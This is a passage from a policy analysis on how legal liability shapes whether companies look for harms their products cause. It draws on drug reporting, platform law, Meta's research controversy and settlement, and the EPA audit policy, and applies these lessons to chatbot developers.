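Consumer chatbots have few of these checks. Some AI laws now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and volunteers collect news reports of harm in public databases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting systems for harm that appears after release. The FDA had authorized 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, and its reporting system already covers them, but *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well that system captures problems specific to AI. No American regulator routinely inspects chatbot companies' logs, and none can order a clinical trial of a chatbot unless it counts as a medical device.

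Lawmakers couldn't copy the drug rules unchanged. The 15-day deadline depends on a label that lists the expected side effects, and chatbots have no such label. A pill also stays the same for years, but a developer may change its model several times while a user is becoming depressed. And regulators can threaten to withdraw a drug's approval, but a developer usually doesn't need approval to sell a chatbot.

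Unlike a drug, a chatbot records the conversation in which the harm may have happened, so in one respect its developer is better placed than a drug company to detect harm. The developer also runs the platform, so under the drug guideline's approach it would have to screen conversations regularly, and the time limit for reporting would start when the user wrote the message. It could not avoid the duty by leaving conversations unread. However, this could produce too many reports to handle. In the earlier example of a chatbot that encouraged self-harm in 6,000 of its five million weekly conversations, the company would have to file about 312,000 reports a year, roughly twice the yearly average for all drugs in Ma and colleagues' study. A regulator would probably have to accept totals for most cases and require individual reports only for deaths and serious injuries.

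The outside database is the hardest part to reproduce for chatbots. Graham could compare patients who took Vioxx with those who didn't because pharmacies and insurers had recorded the prescriptions. A hospital has records of which teenage patients attempted suicide, but normally not of how many hours each one spent with a chatbot. A researcher could ask patients to link their chat histories to their medical records, but if a user had deleted hers, the developer might have the only remaining copy.

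## What have online platforms done when knowledge creates liability?

In the 1990s, American courts had to decide whether an online service became more liable by reading what its users wrote.

CompuServe, an early online service, carried forums and newsletters that outside contractors ran, and it didn't review them before they appeared. When one newsletter allegedly defamed a competitor, a federal court compared CompuServe to a bookstore, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knows or has reason to know what the book contains. The court ruled for CompuServe because it neither knew nor had reason to know what the newsletter contained (*Cubby v. CompuServe*, 1991).

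The online service Prodigy advertised itself as family-friendly. It published rules for posts, screened them for offensive words with software and had people remove posts that broke the rules. In 1994 an anonymous user of a Prodigy message board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud. A New York court ruled the next year that Prodigy's control over its boards made it a publisher, as responsible for a defamatory post as a newspaper is for an article (*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, 1995). The case ended before any trial on damages.

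The choice these rulings created is often called the moderator's dilemma. Screening probably reduced the number of abusive posts on Prodigy, but it made the company more likely to pay for each one it missed. Arlen describes the same problem for companies that monitor their employees. A cautious lawyer would have advised other services to copy CompuServe.

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides, and it protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the bar on publisher liability applies even after a victim tells the service about a defamatory post. The court reasoned that if notice created liability, a service that investigated its own users would receive more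 notice and therefore face more liability.

Section 230 solved Prodigy's problem, but it protects services whether or not they moderate, so it gave them no legal reason to look for harm. How much a platform looks for harm therefore depends mainly on its business interests. In January 2025, for example, Meta announced that it would stop scanning for less serious violations of its rules and wait for users to report them. No change in Section 230 prompted this. Chatbot developers probably can't rely on Section 230 for their products' own answers, because those answers come from the chatbot rather than from another person.

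### Copyright notices

Section 230 doesn't cover copyright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives companies that host users' files a safe harbor if they remove a file promptly once a copyright owner notifies them. They must also remove a file if they know that it infringes copyright, or know facts that make the infringement obvious, but the law doesn't require them to search for infringing files.

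In YouTube's early years, its employees estimated that 75% to 80% of the videos people streamed contained copyrighted material. Viacom, a media company that sued YouTube for $1 billion, used the estimate against it. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the estimate alone didn't show that YouTube knew about any particular infringing video. The ruling offers some reassurance to a developer that wants to measure how common a harm is, because a rate for the whole platform may not count as knowledge of individual cases. It would help much less against a claim like New Mexico's that the company misled the public about its safety.

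Reviewing individual files is riskier. LiveJournal, a blogging company, let moderators check posts to a celebrity gossip forum before they appeared. In 2017 another federal appeals court held that LiveJournal might lose the safe harbor because of this review if the moderators were acting on its behalf.

Internet providers, which carry files without hosting them, must instead have a policy of cutting off repeat copyright infringers when appropriate to qualify for the safe harbor. Cox Communications, a provider with about six million subscribers, lost the safe harbor in an earlier case because it hadn't carried out its policy. It had also deleted notices from one copyright enforcement firm without reading them, after objecting that the notices demanded settlement payments from its customers.

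Sony and other music companies then sued Cox over a later set of 163,148 notices. Cox had sent warnings and suspended accounts, and it said these steps ended 98% of the infringement it identified. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury found that Cox had willfully infringed 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, about $100,000 per work.

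In March 2026, the US Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). It held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, which means it either encouraged the infringement or offered a service with no other substantial use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough to make it liable.

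Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had destroyed the incentive Congress created. She wrote that Cox could now stop responding to notices altogether, and Cox's lawyer had conceded that the safe harbor would no longer have any effect. She was right about the incentive, because if knowledge creates no liability, a provider can read its notices without legal risk but gains no legal protection by acting on them.

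The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for copyright infringement by their users. The decision doesn't settle whether an AI company itself infringes copyright when it trains a model on news articles, as the New York Times alleges OpenAI did.

### Reporting child abuse without a duty to search

Federal law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they have actual knowledge of it, but explicitly doesn't require them to search for it. A large company that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. A company that wanted to avoid the duty to report could therefore choose not to search.

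Most of the largest companies look anyway. The center received about 36 million reports in 2023, nearly all from online companies, and more than 30 million came from Meta's platforms. These numbers would be far smaller if companies always avoided knowledge that creates liability.

One reason is that searching is cheap. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist, developed PhotoDNA, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Companies can run it on billions of uploads without employees having to look at most of them. They also have strong reasons to remove the material, which disgusts users, advertisers and their own staff.

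The law is also lenient about what companies find. A company that reports an image has met its duty, and federal law shields it from most lawsuits over the reporting. It isn't fined for each image, and the number it reports doesn't show that it broke the law. In the earlier model, looking raises the number of known cases but barely changes what the company expects to pay.

Congress had a constitutional reason for leaving the search voluntary. If the government ordered companies to scan private files, courts might treat the companies as police agents searching without a warrant and exclude the evidence from criminal trials. A law requiring companies to test their own chatbots would raise this problem much less, because its purpose wouldn't be to collect evidence against users.

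Voluntary scanning leaves large gaps, however. Apple made only 267 reports in 2023. In 2021 it had announced a system to find known abuse images in users' photos stored on its servers, but it dropped the plan the following year after critics warned that governments could use the system for surveillance. In 2024 a woman whose childhood abuse had been photographed sued Apple on behalf of other victims for abandoning the system, a rare attempt to hold a company liable for choosing not to scan.

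Companies also respond when the law makes scanning itself risky. In December 2020, European privacy rules began to cover messaging services, and Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the European Union. Over the next 18 weeks, reports connected to the EU fell by 58%, according to the center. Other companies kept scanning despite the clear legal risk.

The table compares what these laws do about knowledge.

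| Law | Duty to search | Effect of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | None | Usually none |
| Copyright, for companies that host files | None | Must remove the file to keep the safe harbor |
| Copyright, for internet providers after *Cox* | None | None, unless the provider intended infringement |
| Child abuse reporting | None | Must report, but owes nothing for what it reports |

All four mostly concern what users do. A study of whether a platform's own design harms teenagers is more dangerous for the company, because it can't end its liability by removing a file or sending a report. The company may have to change a profitable product, and until it does, the study is evidence that it knew about the harm.

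### Meta's research after the 2021 leaks

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave The Wall Street Journal and Congress thousands of internal documents. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had those issues. The company, which soon renamed itself Meta, then changed how it handled research on sensitive subjects.

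Four years later, six current and former employees accused Meta of using lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto such research, according to *Former Meta researchers* (2025), an Agence France-Presse article. Bloomberg Government's *Meta ‘Consistently’ Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025) reports that two of them testified to a Senate subcommittee. One, Jason Sattizahn, left Meta in 2024 after six years. The other, Cayce Savage, was a researcher there from 2019 to 2023 and led research on young people's use of its virtual reality headsets.

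According to a letter ten senators sent to Mark Zuckerberg (Senator Blackburn's office, 2025), Meta had a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review before anyone studied subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying or trafficking. Researchers reportedly couldn't ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. When Meta's legal staff refused studies, they reportedly cited the company's reputation and "regulatory concerns". The senators' example of a regulatory concern is avoiding actual knowledge about children on the platform.

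In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn told senators that Meta's lawyers had edited the results of nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. He says they told him that some studies would produce data that was "risky" for Meta to have, that he couldn't analyze other data in ways that might make its products look harmful, and that only certain colleagues could see his findings. After one of his studies linked virtual reality to emotional and psychological harm, particularly in women, a lawyer allegedly told him to remove survey questions on those subjects. He says the lawyer agreed that this was "ridiculous" but insisted on it.

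Cayce Savage wanted to find out how many children under the minimum age were using Meta's headsets and what happened to them while they did. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, she says that Meta's lawyers never let her conduct research with children under 13, even though the company was preparing to lower its minimum age from 13 to 10. She instead read public reviews in Meta's app store and found complaints about children being harmed. Meta approved another of her projects, on ways to establish users' ages, but didn't carry it out. Meta says research leaders dropped it because the company was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replies that the parental controls came out before Meta approved the project.

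The most serious allegation concerns an interview in Germany that a mother had agreed to take part in. Her elder son described what had happened to his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn says Meta erased the resulting evidence of grooming and sexual harm because it was "too risky". Meta neither confirmed nor disputed the events, but said privacy law required companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent.

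Sattizahn and Savage argue that neither COPPA nor the GDPR applied, because the researchers hadn't interviewed the younger boy or recorded anything that identified him. They are probably right about COPPA, but the GDPR is broader and can cover what a relative says about a child if the company could work out who the child is. Meta may have had a genuine privacy concern, although the mother's consent might have allowed it to keep the notes.

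Meta denies that it suppressed research. It told The Washington Post that the researchers had "stitched together" a few examples to fit a false narrative, that it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, and that it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. The company says that its lawyers give advice but never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies to do. It also says it changed its rules to make research more accurate and more useful for product decisions.

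Meta didn't stop doing research altogether, as the number of studies shows, and the researchers don't claim that it did. Sattizahn says that he and the other whistleblowers carried out many of the studies, under the lawyers' restrictions. Some also produced results that Meta would have avoided if it had wanted to remain ignorant. The senators quote a finding from a Meta document that 57.5% of teenagers lied about their age on the company's headsets, and cite a survey in which only 2% of parents had turned on Instagram's parental controls. A 2022 presentation that later came up in the New Mexico case included an estimate of how many teenagers used Instagram in problematic ways.

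Limits on who could read a report may matter as much as vetoes. A company can still learn from a study that only ten people see, and a leak is less likely. But an engineer who never hears that children are being harassed in a virtual room has no reason to redesign the room.

### Can the lawyers' advice stay secret?

The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents in discovery, then demanded them back because they described lawyers' advice. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that attorney-client privilege didn't protect the documents.

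The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023. In two, researchers pass on lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable at their stage of development, because government investigators could use it. A third is about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of pending lawsuits. The fourth is about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

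Williams first rejected the argument that Meta had given up the privilege through its public statements. A Meta executive had said in 2021 that the company didn't commission research and then hide results it disliked, but he hadn't revealed any legal advice. She then applied the crime-fraud exception, under which the privilege doesn't cover advice a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. Some courts extend the exception to other serious misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability while related lawsuits were under way.

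Probable cause is a low standard, and Williams said she wasn't deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice to engage in misconduct. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) reports that Meta called the conversations routine and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". The order supports the whistleblowers' claim that lawyers advised researchers to change their work, but it doesn't settle whether lawyers had the final say.

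The ruling's reasoning is also open to question. Lawyers normally help clients limit their liability, and doing so during a lawsuit isn't usually misconduct. Advice to cut a finding to hide it from investigators is harder to defend, but Williams didn't make clear in the order where acceptable advice ends.

Business groups asked the District's highest court to intervene. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had filed a brief supporting Meta, the court declined in July 2026 because the ruling was not a "clear and indisputable error". That is the demanding test for reversing an order before a case ends, so the decision doesn't mean the higher court agreed with Williams.

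A federal magistrate judge in California reached a different result in the large group of lawsuits against social media companies. State attorneys general wanted an employee's messages with Meta lawyers who had urged changes to a slide deck. In May 2026 Judge Peter Kang refused to apply the crime-fraud exception but ordered Meta to produce the original version of the deck, as Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports.

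Neither ruling binds the other court, so a company can't be sure which approach a judge will take. Kang's approach may be enough for many plaintiffs, who can compare the original slides with the edited ones and see what was removed without reading the lawyers' messages. But if a lawyer stops a study before it begins, there are no slides to compare, and her advice may be the only evidence that anyone proposed the study. Kang's approach therefore gives a company that fears bad results more reason to have lawyers reject studies early than to have them edit reports.

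### Why did Meta change its rules?

Fines, private lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity could each have led Meta to restrict its research. The timing suggests publicity came first. Meta tightened its rules after Haugen's leak, about a year before the federal courts combined the private lawsuits in October 2022 and two years before most of the states sued. Savage says research leaders and a Meta lawyer described the change as a way to protect researchers if their work leaked. In an internal explanation, Meta weighed its "culture of openness" against the risks of conducting and sharing sensitive research.

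By the time the District's four documents were written, Meta's lawyers were worried about investigations and lawsuits. The researchers mention both in their messages, sometimes when discussing similar work. Williams describes the messages without mentioning how a court would calculate a fine, so they aren't evidence that per-person penalties affected the lawyers' advice more than per-day penalties would have.

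Regulators also influenced Meta's policy on age. According to Sattizahn, an internal presentation described lowering the minimum age for its headsets as an "alternative" response to FTC pressure to find and remove underage users. Once Meta admitted ten-year-olds, it had fewer users to remove. The presentation also mentioned growth, and Sattizahn says a research director told him that better age data would force Meta to delete many accounts. Even without fear of fines or lawsuits, Meta might have avoided that data to keep its users.

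Readers can't separate these motives using the documents, because the risks behind them lead to one another. Haugen's leak brought congressional hearings, the hearings encouraged investigations, and both helped plaintiffs' lawyers prepare their cases. A lawyer who blocks a study to prevent the next leak also keeps it from regulators and juries. Lawyers' messages also tend to mention legal risk even when executives care more about the share price.

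A better test would need records of all the studies Meta's researchers proposed, including those lawyers rejected. If rejections rose sharply in late 2021 and stayed level after October 2022, publicity would be the more likely cause. If they rose again when the lawsuits were combined, mainly for studies on subjects in the complaints, private suits would be the more likely cause. The same records from companies that faced similar lawsuits but no major leak would also help. A good start would be the records the senators requested from Meta, which cover all its research proposals about minors under the Social Issues Protocol and the reasons for any rejections.

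### The $18 billion settlement and its auditor

In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the states' federal case against Meta go to trial, partly because the two sides disagreed about how much Meta knew about users under 13. The trial began in August, and Meta settled within ten days. No jury decided whether Meta's handling of research amounted to hiding what it knew or avoiding finding out.

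Meta will pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion under the main agreement, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to roughly $18 billion. About $5.3 billion of this depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and matching the payment, Meta told Scientific American. Meta didn't admit wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether the conditional payments would ever come due, then entered the judgment the day she received it, Daily Journal reports.

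This formula also keeps the guaranteed sum the same whatever Meta's researchers discover about past harm, so Meta has one less reason to avoid studying that harm. But individuals, schools and school districts can still sue, so a new study could cost Meta money.

The agreement's accountability section provides for an independent auditor, whom both Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must approve. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and communications, and question employees, when this is necessary to judge whether Meta is carrying out the terms. The auditor can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding.

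Swift (2026) reports in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that whistleblowers see the auditor as a key part of the agreement, and that New Mexico hadn't been able to get one in its own case. In New Mexico, Meta reports on its own progress. An auditor with access to raw data could discover that Meta had measured something badly or not at all.

Yet the auditor's main task is to check whether Meta follows the agreement, which largely regulates features. For example, Meta must limit most teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. It must also distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults within a year, and meet set accuracy levels. To meet those levels, Meta has to measure how often it gets users' ages wrong, which could reveal many of the underage users it was accused of not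 wanting to know about.

The published terms don't appear to include a similar duty to measure how often teenagers receive sexual messages or see posts about self-harm. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that someone independent should measure the harm young people experience. In a 2021 Instagram survey he helped develop, about 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Meta could keep to every time limit in the agreement without anyone learning whether that figure had changed.

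Scientific American also reports plans for a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online. It could help fill this gap if it surveyed teenagers itself or got detailed data from Meta, but Bansal and Hendrix don't mention the foundation in their account of the agreement.

The auditor can see only unprivileged material. It should still be able to examine raw data, such as how long teenagers spend on Instagram each night, but it may not be able to read an analysis that Meta's lawyers commissioned or a message explaining why they rejected a study. If Meta's lawyers treat research as they allegedly did after 2021, the decisions that led the whistleblowers to come forward will be the hardest for the auditor to examine.

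The public will see even less. JURIST reports that the auditor's findings will appear in summaries, and Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects the full reports to remain confidential. Confidentiality could make Meta's employees more candid with the auditor, since families suing the company would find it harder to get the results. But those families, and parents deciding whether to let a child use Instagram, would have to rely on the summaries.

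## Does leniency for self-discovered violations make firms look harder?

Meta accepted an independent auditor only in order to settle a lawsuit. Governments have also tried to get companies to examine themselves before anyone sues, by promising smaller penalties for violations the companies find and report. American environmental regulators have done this since the 1990s, long enough for researchers to study the results.

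One of the cases that started the debate involved the brewer Coors, which paid for a study of its operations in Golden, Colorado, and learned that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then used the company's findings to seek more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues note in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2002) that the state would never have known about the violations without the study.

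### The Environmental Protection Agency's offer

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. An environmental fine normally has two parts. The first is the economic benefit, which is what a company gained by breaking the rule, for example by putting off a repair. The second is everything above that, which EPA (2000) calls the gravity-based penalty. A company that meets the policy's nine conditions owes no gravity-based penalty, and one that meets all but the first condition owes 25% of it. The agency can still collect the economic benefit either way.

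EPA lists these conditions:

- The company found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system.
- No law required the monitoring that revealed it.
- The company told EPA in writing within 21 days.
- It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway.
- It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days.
- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
- It had no closely related violation at the same site in the past three years, and no pattern of them across its sites in the past five.
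- The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no existing order or agreement.
- The company cooperated.

The 21 days start when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't postpone the deadline by leaving an engineer's report unread. EPA also promises not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations.

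Pfaff and colleagues work out when a company that knows of a violation should accept this offer. Let F be the total fine, x the gravity-based share of it, and p the chance that EPA finds the violation on its own. A company that reports pays only the economic benefit, (1 − x) × F. One that stays silent pays p × F on average. Reporting is cheaper if

x > 1 − p.

The size of the fine cancels out, as in the basic model of monitoring. GTE, a telephone company, had failed to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. Its economic benefit was $52,264 and its gravity-based penalty was about $2.38 million, so reporting made sense if EPA had more than about a 2% chance of finding out.

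The offer is much worse for a factory that saved $800,000 by not repairing its pollution controls and faces a gravity-based penalty of $200,000. Reporting costs it $800,000, while staying silent costs it $300,000 on average if EPA has a 30% chance of catching it.

EPA has a good reason not to also waive the part of the penalty that recovers the economic benefit of a violation. If it did, a factory that expects an inspection every December could turn off its smokestack scrubber in January, claim to discover this in November, and keep the money it had saved, in an example from Pfaff and colleagues.

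### Mostly paperwork

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures in EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication. EPA cited serious harm or danger as the reason for refusing to reduce a penalty fewer than a dozen times. The agency may have been generous, but companies that had caused serious harm also had little reason to apply.

The number of disclosures is a poor measure of how much harm companies found. Pfaff and colleagues compared violations that companies reported between 1994 and 1999 with those in the EPA's ordinary cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17.0% of the ordinary ones. The average fine before any discount was $5,674 for self-reported violations and $17,800 in the agency's administrative cases. Violations of the main ban on discharging pollutants into water without permission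 made up 11% of the administrative cases and 0.03% of the self-reported violations.

A missing report can be dangerous, for example if firefighters enter a building without knowing that it contains acid. The lower fines suggest that most of these weren't. Pfaff and colleagues consider several explanations:

- Paperwork violations save a company little money, so the discount covers nearly the whole fine.
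- Companies may fear that private plaintiffs will use a disclosure about actual pollution.
- Other laws already require companies to monitor many emissions, and violations found that way don't qualify.
- Some companies may confess to minor violations to distract inspectors from major ones.

The researchers couldn't establish which of these mattered most. They doubted the third, because EPA's ordinary enforcement still found many emissions violations that the required monitoring had missed. They also warned that the policy could do more harm than good if it led EPA to spend its time on self-reports of trivial violations.

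### Leniency or fear of inspection?

Companies might accept EPA's offer because of the discount or because they expect an inspector soon. The discount's effect is hard to isolate because EPA offered it nationwide all at once. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. Facilities were also more likely to disclose if their state gave them immunity from prosecution for what they reported. So leniency and the expectation of an inspection both seem to matter.

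*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. It compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that had committed violations without disclosing them. But the second group's violations had come to light in some other way, presumably often through an inspection, so using that group for comparison could hide the effect of inspections on other companies. Toffel and Short's result is therefore more convincing on this point.

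In a separate working paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) asked whether companies improved after disclosing violations. They matched each disclosing facility with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The sample had 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed. The researchers counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, at the facilities that had to report them.

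| Change after disclosure, compared with similar facilities | All disclosers | Clean recent record | At least one recent violation or enforcement action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental releases per year | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |
| Inspections per year | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |

Facilities averaged 1.7 accidental releases a year before disclosure, so the 20% drop meant about 0.35 fewer releases a year. The published version, by Toffel and Short (2011), also found that companies that disclosed improved their compliance with the law.

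Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it can't account for a new plant manager who discloses old violations and also replaces old tanks. Facilities also report their own accidental releases, and those that had disclosed violations got fewer visits from inspectors who might have noticed a missing report. Evidence on routine pollution is less encouraging. Among 178 chemical plants, emissions followed similar trends whether or not a plant had used the Audit Policy, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of a reduction.

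Short later found that facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. Watching worked better than threatening, according to *Virtue or Else* in Stanford Social Innovation Review. The environmental evidence suggests that leniency works best where inspectors already visit, so it may work less well for chatbot developers, who face no routine inspections.

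These studies also count disclosures, and a company can disclose a violation it has known about for years. None directly measures how many audits companies ran because of the policy.

### Do companies that hear more bad news pay more?

Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined more than 1.2 million reports that employees of American public companies made through internal hotlines and websites. Companies with more reports had fewer legal problems afterward. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of these systems, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly active one, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. This is the opposite of what we would expect if learning about problems generally made companies more vulnerable to fines and lawsuits.

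This correlation may partly reflect trust in managers. Employees speak up more when they trust their managers, and trustworthy managers probably get their companies sued less anyway. Many complaints also concern a particular supervisor or colleague, so the company can settle the matter before anyone hires a lawyer. A developer that discovers its chatbot makes thousands of users more isolated has no such quick remedy.

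American public companies have also had to provide a channel for complaints about accounting since 2002, so they didn't freely choose to have one. The finding is still evidence against a simple rule that more internal knowledge means more liability. It fits the model if companies act on enough of the reports to reduce their liability by more than the evidence in the reports increases it.

### Keeping the findings out of court

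Legislators can also protect self-audits by making the results privileged, so that opponents can't use them in court. Unlike a lower fine, which reduces what a company owes the government after it reports, a privilege keeps the findings from making the company more likely to have to pay. It can apply against private plaintiffs as well as the government.

Pfaff and colleagues list 25 states that had created some kind of privilege for environmental audits by August 2001, 20 of which also offered immunity for violations that companies reported. EPA attacked these laws as "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take back enforcement powers it had delegated to the states. A 1998 survey of manufacturers by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no sign that the laws had increased auditing, but many of them were only a few years old, so the survey may have come too early to detect a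 change. Guerrero and Innes later found that limited protections did better than sweeping immunity, which suggests that the details of a law matter more than whether a state has one.

Federal law has given lenders a narrower privilege since 1996. A bank can check itself for illegal discrimination by sending a Black tester and a white tester with the same income and credit history to ask about a mortgage. If the bank treats them differently, neither regulators nor rejected applicants can use the results against it in a discrimination case. The bank has to correct any likely violation, and it loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results or cites them in its defense. It must still say whether it ran a test and how.

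The self-testing privilege covers only tests that create new information. If a bank analyzes old loan applications and finds that it rejected Black applicants more often than similar white ones, the analysis isn't privileged under this rule, so lenders often run such analyses through their lawyers. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often banks use the privilege, but its narrowness probably limits its appeal.

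A chatbot developer with the same privilege could safely have testers pose as depressed fifteen-year-olds. The privilege would not protect a count of harmful replies in a sample of stored conversations, because that evidence already exists. The rule would encourage simulated tests but leave it as risky as before to estimate how often harmful replies occur.

Hospitals have broader protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets them send reports and analyses of medical errors to specialized patient safety organizations that compare cases from many hospitals. Plaintiffs generally can't get these reports, but they can still get the patient's medical record. A woman who received the wrong drug can therefore prove what happened to her without the hospital's analysis of why.

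In 2019 the inspector general of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services reported that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent future harm. The 80% figure reflects the hospitals' own opinions, and some may have joined partly because of a separate rule on hospital safety programs. Even with the privilege available, hospitals failed to capture about half of the harm to Medicare patients in a sample from 2018, the inspector general reported in 2025.

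Patients' advocates object that secrecy can hide negligence, and in 2004 Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of medical errors. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that hospitals couldn't use the federal privilege to withhold incident reports that state law required them to keep. Other hospitals have had similar disputes over which records exist only for the safety program.

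Under the hospital model, a bereaved family could get the chatbot transcript and the flags but not the developer's study of how often similar conversations occurred. The family could still show what the chatbot told their son, but they would have much more trouble proving that managers knew about the danger, which can decide whether they win punitive damages. A court could reduce that problem by withholding the privilege from a company that found a serious danger and didn't correct it, as the lending rule does.

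### The Texas and Colorado defenses

Texas's TRAIGA removes liability when a company discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. An internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risks, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The provision doesn't require the company to report the violation, and it doesn't explicitly require the company to fix it.

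The defense is an odd fit for a law that mostly bans intentional conduct, because a company that built a chatbot to encourage self-harm would already know this without a red team. The defense is more useful to a company whose testers unexpectedly find that its chatbot encourages self-harm. Without the defense, a prosecutor might argue that the company meant the harm to continue because it kept the product running after reading the test results.

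Colorado's legislature wrote a stricter version into its AI Act in 2024, though it has since postponed the act and debated replacing it. To qualify, a company had to discover the violation through feedback, red-teaming or internal review, fix it, and otherwise comply with a recognized risk framework. The company also had to prove that it had met these conditions. Requiring a fix makes this version better for users, because a company gets no leniency for finding a problem until it has fixed it.

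Neither defense would stop a private lawsuit under other laws. A Texas family suing for negligence could ask for the red team's report in discovery. A Colorado job applicant who thinks an automated system rejected her because of her race can still sue under older discrimination laws. Either plaintiff could use the same document that protected the company from state penalties.

The defenses can also save a developer too little money to justify the cost of a test. Suppose a Texas developer would owe $200,000, the maximum for a violation that it can't cure, and the attorney general has a 5% chance of finding out. Even though the defense removes the whole fine, it saves the developer only $10,000 on average. A $50,000 red-team exercise wouldn't be worth running for that reason alone. The defense is worth even less for curable violations, because the 60-day cure period already protects the company.

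A company can wait to raise the defense until the attorney general sues, so neither state is likely to receive thousands of reports of trivial violations. But they also learn nothing from violations that companies find and quietly fix.

An EPA-style program for chatbots would probably attract the same kind of paperwork as EPA's own program. Some companion chatbot laws require the product to remind users that it isn't human. A developer could easily count the conversations in which a reminder failed to appear, report them and fix the fault quickly. It would gain much less by reporting that its chatbot had encouraged users to stop taking their medication, because EPA's conditions exclude violations that cause serious harm.

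EPA's exclusion of violations found through legally required monitoring would matter too. A violation found through the crisis protocol that California requires might earn no discount. A voluntary study of how often the chatbot made suicidal users worse could qualify, but not if it uncovered serious harm, which is what it would be looking for. A legislature that wanted developers to run the study would have to offer at least a partial discount when it found serious harm, and accept that some companies would pay less for injuring people.

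### Protecting the auditor instead

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a safe harbor for outside auditors and researchers rather than for the companies they examine. Some AI companies' terms of service let them suspend the accounts of people who test a model for dangerous behavior, or threaten those people with legal action. An auditing firm might also fear a lawsuit if an honest report lowered a developer's share price. Because auditors usually have far less money than developers, they might turn down work on the most dangerous systems.

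The safe harbor would protect good-faith testing from lawsuits and account suspensions. In return, researchers would have to disclose problems responsibly, avoid misusing sensitive information and otherwise obey the law. Developers could adopt much of this by contract, without new legislation. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues also support safe harbors for outside evaluators.

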